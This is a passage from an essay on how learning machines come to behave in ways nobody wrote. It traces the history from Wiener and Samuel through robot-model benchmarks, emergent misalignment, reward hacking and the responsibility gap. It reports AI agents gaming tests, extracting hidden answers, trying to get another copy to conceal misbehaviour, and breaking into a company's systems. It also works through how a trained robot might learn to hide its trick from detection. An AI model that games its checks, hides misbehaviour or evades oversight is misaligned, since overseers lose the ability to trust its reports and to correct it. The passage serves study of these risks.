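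His evidence was a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Such machines, he wrote, "escape from the completely effective control" of the people who make them. Wiener allowed that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but they may need longer to understand it than it needs to act. He compared their position to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles work but the patient cannot feel where his limbs are, and so cannot stand. Someone who has an off switch but learns too late when to press it is not much better off. (Wiener also drew on fairy tales about wishes granted too literally, which is a separate argument about badly chosen goals.)

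Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. In the passages reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine has no will and that, apart from the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought anyone who denied this must either believe in magic or think human will is an illusion.

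Ada Lovelace had made much the same point in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered that machines often took him by surprise. He thought it a mistake to assume that someone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. He also suggested programming something like a child's mind, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then educating it. He expected that its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

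Samuel's program was simple enough to show who was right. As Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, explained, he gave it the rules, a sense of direction and a list of board features that might matter. It judged a position by a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures one feature, such as how many more pieces the program has than its opponent, and each w is the weight the program gives that feature. Suppose the only two features are extra pieces, with a weight of 4, and extra available moves, with a weight of 1. A position where the program has one more piece than its opponent but three fewer moves scores 4 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = 1, which is slightly good. If learning raises the second weight to 2, the same position scores −2 and the program avoids it.

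The program adjusted the weights by looking several moves ahead and comparing its score for the current position with its score for the position it predicted it would reach. If the later score was higher, the first had been too low. The program tracked which features tended to go with such errors and changed their weights accordingly, while playing against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed. After 8 or 10 hours, it played better than Samuel did.

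Samuel was right that all of this followed from rules he had written. Anyone with enough time could have recalculated every move by hand, and the program had no will of its own. But Samuel had not known what the rules would produce. He wrote that the right weights for his features were "unknown and unspecified", and so were their signs, which means he had not told the program whether a given feature was good or bad. "Put in" can mean caused or foreseen. Someone who programs a computer to find the millionth prime number has put in everything that determines the answer but still does not know what it is. Wiener was right that controlling a machine requires foreseeing what it will do as well as causing it.

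The two men were partly talking past each other, because Wiener's argument did not depend on machines having a will. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness" about what machines can and cannot do. Samuel was never persuaded. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and Samuel (1981) saw in the later Wiener an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He preferred Wiener's 1952 view that machines merely embody our own stupidity. By 1981 events seemed to support Samuel, since computers had done a great deal of good and had not taken control of anyone.

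Samuel's argument is weaker for today's machines because their engineers specify much less. Samuel picked the features himself, but the engineers of a modern network usually leave them to training, and the examples may come from millions of people who did not know they were helping to program anything. Nobody intended the resulting behaviour, so it is hard to attribute it to the programmer's intentions.

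### Two rules that fit the same lessons

The code of a modern network reveals little about how the network will behave, since nearly the same code could produce a robot arm that sorts mugs or a program that identifies birds. The behaviour depends on the weights, which training selects for a low total error on the training data:

total error = Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is the right answer and f(xᵢ) is the network's answer. The sum covers only examples in the data, so two sets of weights can have the same total error and behave quite differently on inputs outside the data.

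Take an arm that has to reach for a bottle on a shelf. The camera reports the bottle's position v, and the arm reaches for the point

g = a·v + b

where a and b are the only two weights. In every training example the bottle stands at the 40 cm mark. One rule that fits is "go to where the bottle is", with a = 1 and b = 0. Another is "go to the 40 cm mark", with a = 0 and b = 40. Both have an error of zero, and so does every other pair for which 40a + b = 40. If somebody then moves the bottle to 55 cm, the first rule still finds it and the second closes the gripper on air.

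The rule the arm learns can depend on a choice that looks trivial, such as the unit in which the camera reports positions. Suppose both weights start at zero and the engineers apply the learning rule from the mug-gripping arm, with steps small enough for the weights to settle. If the camera reports centimetres, training ends close to a = 0.999 and b = 0.025, and the arm finds the moved bottle. If the camera reports metres, the same procedure ends close to a = 0.14 and b = 0.34, and the arm reaches for the 42 cm mark, missing the bottle by 13 cm. This happens because training changes a in proportion to v, so a accounts for nearly all of the adjustment when v is 40 and very little of it when v is 0.4. Both arms have perfect training scores, and an engineer choosing the unit would not think of it as deciding how the robot behaves.

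A second example with the bottle at 50 cm would solve the problem, because only a = 1 and b = 0 fits both examples. This is why developers want varied training data. But a camera image contains many thousands of numbers, and developers cannot vary everything in it separately, so a shadow or the colour of the table may happen to appear alongside the right answer throughout training.

### Robots that reach for thin air

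Real robot models make the same mistake. Many developers now build vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks with the objects shifted by amounts too small to notice. A model can therefore pass by memorising the movements.

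They tested three well-known models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, and moved the objects further. Success rates that had been above 90% mostly fell to zero. The arm went to where the object had stood in training, which is almost exactly the 40 cm rule. When the researchers removed the salad dressing, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually was. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it still picked up the salad dressing. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models rely on rote memorisation. That seems a little too sweeping for π0.5, which had more varied training and still succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks after the objects moved.

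In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test of ten models under seven kinds of change, and turned it into a benchmark of 10,030 tasks. The table gives success rates on that benchmark for two of the ten models, both of which succeeded at least 94% of the time on the original tasks. It also includes one of these two models after extra training on varied scenes, and a newer method from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), which describes the arm's movements relative to the camera's view instead of the room.

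| What the testers changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, extra training | Newer method (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 14% | 56% | 93% | 70% |
| Arm's starting pose | 6% | 22% | 30% | 66% |
| Wording of the instruction | 59% | 81% | 86% | 80% |
| Lighting | 85% | 93% | 95% | 98% |
| Background | 81% | 91% | 94% | 93% |
| Image noise | 79% | 79% | 89% | 84% |
| Layout of objects | 69% | 69% | 78% | 82% |

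The fairly good scores for reworded instructions were misleading. OpenVLA-OFT coped with new wording largely because the wording had little effect on what it did. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, the model did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the arm still tended to reach for the soup.

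The extra training used more than 20,000 demonstrations and raised the overall score from 68% to about 80%. It almost solved the camera problem but helped little with the starting pose. The new score may overstate the model's ability, because the researchers generated the new scenes with the same tools as the test.

More recent results are better but still uneven. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven models through 93,800 simulated attempts, with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. The models' success rates ranged from 79% to 97% under normal conditions, but from 40% to 63% with disturbances. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both scored 95% under normal conditions, but 57% and 50% respectively with disturbances. Adding a distracting phrase to the instruction reduced the success rates of two of the seven models almost to zero, while the other five kept at least 60% of their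 normal success. An inspector could not have told from the normal scores alone which models would fail.

Some of this decline has causes other than learning the wrong rule. Blocking part of the camera's view was the most damaging disturbance overall, and a person who couldn't see the bottle would struggle too. The arm that reaches for a missing bottle is better evidence that the robot learned the wrong rule, because the camera images clearly showed that the bottle was gone.

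Other tests suggest that the problem is shrinking. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a newer model scored 97% on LIBERO. Without extra training, it scored 80% on LIBERO-Plus, where π0 scored 54%. *MESA* (2026) also qualifies the finding about ignored instructions, because robot models built on networks already trained on pictures and text followed instructions well, although unfamiliar positions and objects still reduced their success.

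Results on physical robots are similar but come from few trials. The model in *WLA³* (2026) averaged 82% over six tasks with new object positions, lighting and backgrounds. In *Juno* (2026), an arm succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts against a new background, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 53% and 89%. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports tests with the camera in a position not used in training. The improved method closed a laptop lid in 30 out of 30 attempts but hung headphones on a stand in only 14 out of 30, compared with 5 out of 30 for a standard method.

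These experiments show that a learned rule can pass its tests and then fail when something ordinary changes. None of them measured danger. Most of the tests took place in simulation, and an arm that misses its object fails at its task but hurts nobody. The harm from such a failure depends on what the machine is holding or driving.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Failures of this kind leave a machine less capable, but language models, the networks behind chatbots, can stay capable while their apparent character changes. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The set contained 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that had a security hole in it. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

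Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned separate copies of the model on correct or incorrect answers. They then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions and counted the answers that showed intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The copies trained on correct advice did not develop the problem, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause.

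As in the bottle problem, two rules fit the training examples equally well: "give bad advice about cars" and "be a harmful adviser". They lead to different answers only when somebody asks about something other than cars. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that the model picks up the second rule. They used a technique that separates a network's internal activity into recognisable patterns, and identified one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

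The effect does not need much data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) at the research group EleutherAI trained a small open model on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice. About 45% of its answers to a similar set of questions were then misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 300, had roughly the same effect. All the models they tested, from several developers, became misaligned.

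They also looked for the examples that did the most damage. Removing the most influential fifth of the data reduced the rate from 45% to 40%, but removing the least influential fifth raised it to nearly 55%. A filter that scored examples by how harmful they looked was worse at finding the most influential ones, which differed from one model to another. Someone who read the data beforehand would have recognised the advice as bad but could not have said which examples mattered most.

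*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misbehaviour as broad but uneven across questions. The results therefore don't support the idea that a model turns evil all at once, as a comparison with Frankenstein's creature might suggest. Zhang and colleagues could also partly predict, from a model's internal activity before fine-tuning, how it would answer afterwards. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, about 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the damage from the insecure code.

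The experiments were also artificial, because the researchers deliberately taught the models bad answers. Wang and colleagues saw much less of the effect with text that people had written naturally. A more realistic route is reward hacking, in which a model in training collects the reward without doing the task properly. Paulo and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues from November 2025 in which training on such episodes made a model misbehave generally. Wang and colleagues had found a narrower effect in a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. It is still unclear how often ordinary training causes such behaviour, and that matters more than how badly a model behaves after training on 6,000 pieces of deliberately bad advice.

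### Tay and learning in use

All of these machines learned before anybody used them, but some systems also learn while in use. The best-known example of this going wrong is Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016, designed it to talk like an American teenager, and said it would get smarter the more people talked to it. Users sent it large numbers of abusive messages, and within hours it was posting racist and sexist ones. Microsoft took it offline in less than a day, apologised, and said a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness the company had overlooked.

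The chatbot Tay picked up its language from the people it met, as Frankenstein's creature did, though unlike the creature it had no feelings. It is weaker evidence about learning than its fame suggests, because users produced some of the worst messages by telling it to repeat what they typed, which requires no learning. Tay does illustrate a limit of testing before release. Microsoft had tested it with various groups of users, but strangers then supplied material that those tests had not covered. Engineers can stop a system from learning from such material by freezing its weights, but then it no longer adapts.

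### Animals, children and ordinary software

A fair objection is that none of this is unusual. Dogs bite without being told to, children pick up habits their parents never taught them, and large programs have baffled their programmers for decades. Society copes with all three, even though no one can inspect a dog's mind.

Animals are the closest precedent. A trainer rewards a dog for what it does but cannot be certain what it has learned. A dog that sits reliably in the kitchen may ignore the same command in the park. A learning machine is in some ways easier to deal with, because engineers can copy it, run it through a million simulated situations and restore last week's version. Wang and colleagues also found a pattern inside the network and weakened it.

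But people have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know roughly how they misbehave. A growl gives some warning, and a dog that is gentle with one child will probably be gentle with another. Children share most of their nature with the adults who raise them, and they grow up slowly under supervision. We have no such experience with robot models, and their mistakes don't follow the patterns we expect from people. Someone who can put the salad dressing in a basket will notice when it is missing, but the tested robots' success at the task didn't predict whether they would notice.

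The comparison with ordinary software is less convincing. Once programmers had found the overflowing number in Maner's hospital computer, they could fix it without changing anything else. Engineers who trace a network's mistake in the same way find a very long series of multiplications, all carried out correctly, so there is no single fault to fix.

Medicine may offer a better model. Doctors have long used drugs that nobody fully understood, because trials showed that they worked and were reasonably safe. Regulators could likewise rely on testing where they cannot explain a learning machine's behaviour. However, a drug trial on adults provides little evidence about infants, and a robot's test results are similarly limited to the conditions of the test.

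### A verdict under the four tests

Behaviour that nobody wrote is a new pathway to harm for machines, though not for animals. Earlier machines did harm because a part broke, because they followed a rule that somebody had written, or because a person misused them. A trained machine can do harm even when every part works and every line of code is correct, because training selected a rule that happened to fit the data. The resulting harms are familiar, so the behaviour is not new under the outcome test. Scale is not the main issue either, since a single robot arm can learn the wrong rule.

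The safeguard test gives a mixed result. Engineers check conventional programs by reading the code, but that fails here even when they do it properly. Testing still works, but only for the conditions the testers thought of, and a good score under normal conditions is weak evidence about any others. Fences and force limits work as well as ever because they do not depend on why the arm moved. The risk is therefore new where people relied on inspecting the program, but not where a physical barrier would have stopped the machine anyway.

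## Orders carried out too literally

The arm that reached for the 40 cm mark had learned the wrong rule, but the scoring was sound, because the arm would have scored badly as soon as somebody moved the bottle. A machine can also score very well without doing what its owner wanted, because the score measures something else. Storytellers have described servants like this since antiquity.

### The pestle, the broom and the golem

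The oldest known version of the sorcerer's apprentice story is in Lucian's *Philopseudes sive incredulus*, a Greek satire of the second century AD, which H. W. and F. G. Fowler translated in 1905. In it, Eucrates tells his guests about an Egyptian magician who could dress a broom or a pestle in clothes, speak a spell over it and send it to draw water and cook. Eucrates hid in a dark corner and overheard the spell. The next day, while the magician was at the market, he used it to turn a pestle into a water-carrier. When it had brought a full pitcher, he told it to stop, but it kept fetching water until the house was full. He cut it in two with an axe, and then both halves fetched water until the magician returned.

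Lucian was making fun of people who believe such things. Goethe turned the tale into a poem in 1797 and changed one detail. His apprentice has forgotten the spell that stops the broom, whereas Eucrates never learned it.

Neither servant misunderstands its order. Eucrates asks for water and gets it, but he does not say how much and has no effective way to stop the supply. Either an order for a set amount, such as three pitchers, or a working stopping spell would have saved the house.

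The early legends hardly support the golem's reputation for obeying too literally. Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*, an encyclopaedia entry by the historian Gershom Scholem with an addition by Moshe Idel, traces the story to a few lines of the Talmud. A rabbi named Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zera, who speaks to him, gets no answer and tells him to return to his dust. The man's only fault is his silence. Vudka (2020), in *The Golem in the age of artificial intelligence*, quotes Idel's explanation that making a man tested the maker's religious perfection. A rabbi who could make one that spoke would have come close to God's creation of Adam.

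In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, Jewish mystics in Germany developed a ritual for creating a golem. They walked around a figure of fresh earth while reciting combinations of letters, and according to Scholem they expected the ritual to have no practical use. Golems that work as servants appear in German Jewish legend only from the fifteenth century. Dangerous golems appear later still, in stories about Rabbi Elijah of Chelm, who died in 1583. In these stories the golem grows every day, and somebody has to stop it from overpowering the household by rubbing out the first letter of *emet* (truth) on its forehead, which leaves *met* (dead).

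The most famous version, about Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague, is also the least authentic. Loew died in 1609, and nothing from his lifetime connects him with a golem. Scholem thought storytellers transferred the legend to him in the second half of the eighteenth century, while other scholars favour the early nineteenth. In the legend, Loew's golem runs amok and endangers lives. The idea that he made it to defend the Jews of Prague against accusations of ritual murder is a modern literary invention. It appears in a book that Judah Rosenberg published in 1909 and presented as an early manuscript.

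In most of these versions the danger is the golem's strength, not the way it carries out orders. A partial exception is the version Jakob Grimm printed in 1808. The golem has grown so tall that its owner cannot reach its forehead, so he orders it to pull off his boots. It obeys and bends down, and he rubs out the letter on its forehead. But he has not thought about the weight of the clay, which falls on him and crushes him.

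### Wiener's literal-minded magic

Wiener, who had argued with Samuel about control, also used such tales to warn about badly chosen goals. In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), he retells "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. An English couple acquire a dried paw that grants three wishes, and they wish for £200. Soon a man arrives from the factory where their son works, tells them that their son has died in an accident, and offers them £200 in sympathy. They wish their son back, hear a knock at the door, and use the last wish to send his ghost away. Wiener concludes that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for".

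Wiener expected the same of automatic machines, especially ones that learn. He had already given two examples in his 1960 essay. In the first, engineers program a bottle factory for maximum output, and its owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The second is a machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Its designers would have to train it on a war game, because humanity would probably not survive enough real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may produce a policy that wins on points and sacrifices everything else, including national survival.

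The fairy tales fit this argument less well than Wiener suggested. A paw that was merely literal could have produced the £200 from a forgotten savings account. Instead it uses about the worst way to deliver the money, and in the story an Indian holy man enchanted it to teach people not to defy fate. Wiener also lists the jinni of the *Arabian Nights*, which has vowed to kill whoever frees it from its jar. These stories are about malice or punishment. A learning machine takes whichever route to its goal scored well in training. That route may be harmless, and the machine has no tendency to choose the worst one.

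Wiener's better argument, which does not need magic, starts from the fact that people usually reach a goal by checking their progress and correcting course, as a factory manager does when he sees the warehouse filling up. If engineers build the whole process into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, they have to foresee every step. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over. He thought fail-safe devices were useful but insufficient. Engineers can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding when it breaks down, but only because they already know that pumps can explode.

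For tasks with no formal rule for judging success, such as translation, he recommended keeping a person involved. An expert would judge the machine's translations and teach it as a schoolteacher teaches pupils.

### From a wish to a score

Designers of learning machines face a mathematical form of the same problem. The mug-gripping arm learned by reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes a reward and an algorithm searches for the policy that collects the most of it. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The usual objective is

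π* = the policy π with the highest E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. E means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Only the rewards in this formula represent what the designer wants, so anything the designer forgot to reward doesn't affect which policy is best.

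*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. It is not clear how to define the reward, which the program has to calculate from the robot's sensor data. If a simple formula only roughly captures the task, the robot may score well without doing what people want.

Suppose a designer wants a clean floor. The robot's daily score is the drop in the amount of dust visible to its camera, minus the effort it uses. Each morning there are 10 units of dust. Vacuuming removes them all with 3 units of effort, for a score of 10 − 3 = 7. Hanging a cloth over the camera also removes all the dust from view, but takes only 1 unit of effort, for a score of 10 − 1 = 9.

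The robot needs no cunning to learn to cover its camera with a cloth. Training consists of many separate trials, each starting with a dusty floor and an uncovered camera. In one trial, an unusual movement happens to drop a cloth on the lens. The reward is 9 instead of 7, so the algorithm makes that movement more likely, just as it reinforced a successful grasp by the mug-gripping arm.

If the rewards of later days count too, the outcome depends on details that seem to have nothing to do with cheating. Say that the robot cannot take the cloth off again and nobody does it for the robot. The next morning the camera sees no dust, so there is no drop to reward, and the trick has earned 9 points once. With γ = 0.9, vacuuming every day is worth

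7 + 0.9 × 7 + 0.81 × 7 + … = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70

and the best policy is to clean. If γ is below 2/9, or about 0.22, later days count for so little that covering the camera is better. Now suppose that a helpful owner removes the cloth and sweeps the floor every evening. Covering the camera is then worth 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90, and further training will teach a robot that used to clean to stop.

The designer could make vacuuming a better choice than covering the camera by setting a penalty of more than 2 points for covering it. But the robot might then turn its camera towards a clean wall, which takes an effort of 2 and earns 8. If the designer rewards the amount of dust in the bag, the robot can tip the bag out and vacuum up the same dust again. The designer has to anticipate every trick that earns more than honest cleaning, because the robot could learn any that are missed during training.

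A robot too clumsy to hide a mess with a cloth would simply clean it up. Wiener likewise noticed that people's careless goals did less damage in the past because nobody had the means to carry them out fully. So the same reward that worked for last year's machine may fail with a more capable one.

### Machines that game their scores

Christiano and colleagues tried something close to Wiener's schoolteacher. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and chose the clip that looked better. A second network, the reward predictor, learned to score the behaviour in a way that matched these choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores it gives to two clips, its estimate of the probability that a person prefers the first is

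P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With scores of 2 and 1, for example, P is about 73%. The robot meanwhile trained to raise the predicted score. About an hour of human attention was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to write a reward for by hand.

But a reward based on human judgement can fail when the judges make mistakes. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post about the same work, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it, and the people watching rewarded it. The researchers dealt with this particular problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

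That robot was a research toy, but current software agents game their scores on much harder tasks. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR then estimates the model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time.

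METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol as cheating when it exploited a bug in the test or used a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up, and METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts.

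| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR judged from other evidence that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, so the highest figure does not mean that it can do six weeks of skilled work. Because of the cheating, people who rely on such tests to decide whether a model is safe to release could not tell how capable this one was.

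METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions. It also cautions that the wording of tasks and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

METR found such open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more if a later model showed far fewer problems, since that model might only have learned to hide them. OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

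The cleaning robot shows how this could happen. Suppose the designer deducts 10 points whenever somebody notices the cloth, which happens with probability q. Covering the camera then scores 9 − 10q on average, which is less than vacuuming scores if q is above 0.2. Training may therefore teach the robot to clean, but it could also favour a less noticeable cloth, which raises the reward too.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, measured how often agents take a shortcut when an honest solution is available. They gave seven agents small data-analysis problems and told them to get the best score on a public test. In one type of problem, the agent had to predict a number for each record, and records from the same source, such as one customer, appeared in both the training data and the public test. Part of the number depended only on the customer, so a program that looked up the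 same customer's earlier numbers scored much better than an honest program that learned the general pattern. This advantage vanished on a hidden test with new customers.

Across all tasks, two language models acting as judges classified 57% of the runs as reward hacking. Rates for individual agents ranged from 21% for Kimi K2.5, which often ran no experiments, to 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. A third judge, from a developer whose agents were not in the study, gave a similar overall figure.

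Some of these runs look more like a debatable method than like cheating. A shop wants to predict what its existing customers will buy, and looking up their earlier purchases is a sensible way to do that. Half the runs are better evidence because their instructions explicitly warned against this kind of shortcut. Overall, the warning reduced the rate of shortcuts only from 60% to 54%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62% to 38%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro took shortcuts more often with the warning than without it.

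Other studies disagree about how common the behaviour is and whether it is growing. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tools and found far lower rates than Prasad and colleagues did. Of two related models from the developer DeepSeek, the one trained with reinforcement learning exploited loopholes in 13.9% of cases, against 0.6% for the other. This fits the idea that training on scores teaches models to chase scores, although it is one comparison within one family. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that newer and more capable reasoning models from Anthropic gamed its programming problems less than older ones did. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such work, warns against pooling the rates because they depend on the task, the agent's tools and what counts as an exploit. The studies establish that current agents game their scores, but not how often they do so in general.

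### Does the genie understand the wish?

People often explain these results by comparing the machine to a genie that takes words too literally. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), the AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued that this comparison makes no sense for a highly intelligent machine. He criticized a thought experiment in which people program a superintelligence to make everyone happy, and it forces them all onto a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. He argued that the machine would have to know that people object and that its programmers can make mistakes, yet still treat their definition of happiness as infallible. A machine with such poor reasoning, he thought, would make mistakes in everything else too, and so would never become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

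Rob Bensinger had answered an earlier version of this argument in a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He argued that a machine acts on the goals its makers gave it, even if it understands perfectly what people meant. A tax lawyer, similarly, may understand exactly what a law is for and still spend all day looking for ways around it. Bensinger also thought the timing was a problem, because the makers have to set the goals while the machine is still too simple to understand them, and by the time it does understand, it has no reason to replace them.

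Language models support Loosemore's side on one point. Current models usually understand what people mean, including much that they leave unsaid. Asked how to get a clean floor, a model will not suggest covering a camera. Language models also weaken Bensinger's point about the order of events. Developers first train a network on huge amounts of text, from which it learns what people tend to mean, and only then train it to act as an agent. In that later training, developers can therefore refer to wishes the model already understands.

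However, the experiments support Bensinger's main distinction. Prasad and colleagues examined the runs that both judges had classified as reward hacking. For six of the seven agents, the record showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of these runs. In about a third of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned whether the method was valid but submitted the result anyway. Those runs were not cases of an order taken too literally, because the agent had expressed doubt about its method before going ahead.

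The evidence is weaker for other agents, which may have known they were taking a shortcut without knowing that nobody wanted it. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 78% of its reward-hacking runs and questioned it in about 1%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found a written rationale in 72% of exploits, often one that treated the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. These agents may have misjudged what the user wanted, which would be an error of understanding. *EvilGenie* also found much more gaming when the problem was ambiguous. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

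"Doesn't care" may also suggest more than the results show, because it implies that the machine has a settled goal of its own. In Prasad and colleagues' study, the same agent would take the shortcut in one run and ignore it in another with the same structure. That looks more like a habit strengthened by training than a deliberate plan.

The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If machines misunderstand instructions, people should write clearer ones, but if they understand and training has rewarded something else, developers have to change the training or close the loopholes. Explicit warnings did little in *BAITBENCH*. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes that made the tasks harder to exploit removed 88% of the exploits without making the models worse at the tasks. The two studies used different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable, but together they suggest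 that better wording will not be enough.

### A familiar trick and its safeguards

Harm from gamed scores is new for machines, but employers and governments have long faced it from people. In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi paid a bounty for every rat's tail, so residents cut off the tails and let the rats go on breeding. A thermostat next to a lamp also responds to the wrong thing, but it will never move the lamp to reduce how often the heating runs.

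The safeguards are also partly familiar. Organisations have auditors because people should not keep their own scores, and a designer can likewise measure the dust with a second camera that the robot cannot reach. This works as long as the machine cannot influence the check. It becomes harder when the only check is a person judging work they do not fully understand, or when the machine can search for loopholes faster than anyone can close them. On the safeguard test, clearer orders often fail and independent checks still work, though they may not keep up with more capable machines.

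The risk of machines carrying out orders too literally is real, but its size is uncertain. Most of the measured cases did no more harm than spoiling a test result, but in July 2026 agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

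## Who answers for a machine that learned

In *Frankenstein*, the creature's first murder victim is a boy. The creature hides a stolen portrait in the clothes of Justine, the family's servant, and she is executed for the murder. Victor knows she is innocent but does not tell the court about the creature because he expects people to think him mad. He neither ordered nor foresaw the killing, but Shelley gives readers good reason to blame him, since he made the creature and then abandoned it.

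The makers of a learning machine are in a similar position when it does damage by following a rule that nobody wrote or taking an unwanted shortcut. Some philosophers think such cases may involve a "responsibility gap", where we cannot fairly hold any person responsible for a harm because nobody could foresee or control what the machine did.

### The argument from control

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term in 2004. His argument has four steps:

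1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that goes on learning in use cannot predict or control everything it does.
3. It would therefore be unfair to hold anybody responsible for some of its actions.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

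Ordinary machines fit the first step well. The operating manual tells the owner what the machine will do, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the owner. Matthias holds the owner responsible if somebody burns the house down with a candle that works normally, and the manufacturer if the candle explodes. Sometimes he blames nobody, as when a NASA technician steers a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars and it falls into a hole. Radio signals take 20 minutes to reach Mars, so the technician is not at fault and society bears the loss.

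Matthias then supposes that the vehicle learns from pictures of the ground it has crossed, and that it falls into a hole because of something it learned on Mars. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written. In another example, an office building's lifts learn its traffic patterns, and one leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but cannot predict what a particular lift will do on a given morning. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so an error no longer shows that somebody did their job badly.

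The second step seems to demand too much foresight, however. Suppose a company runs 1,000 of these lifts, each makes 1,000 trips a day, and one trip in a million strands somebody. The expected number of stranded passengers is

1,000 × 1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 per day

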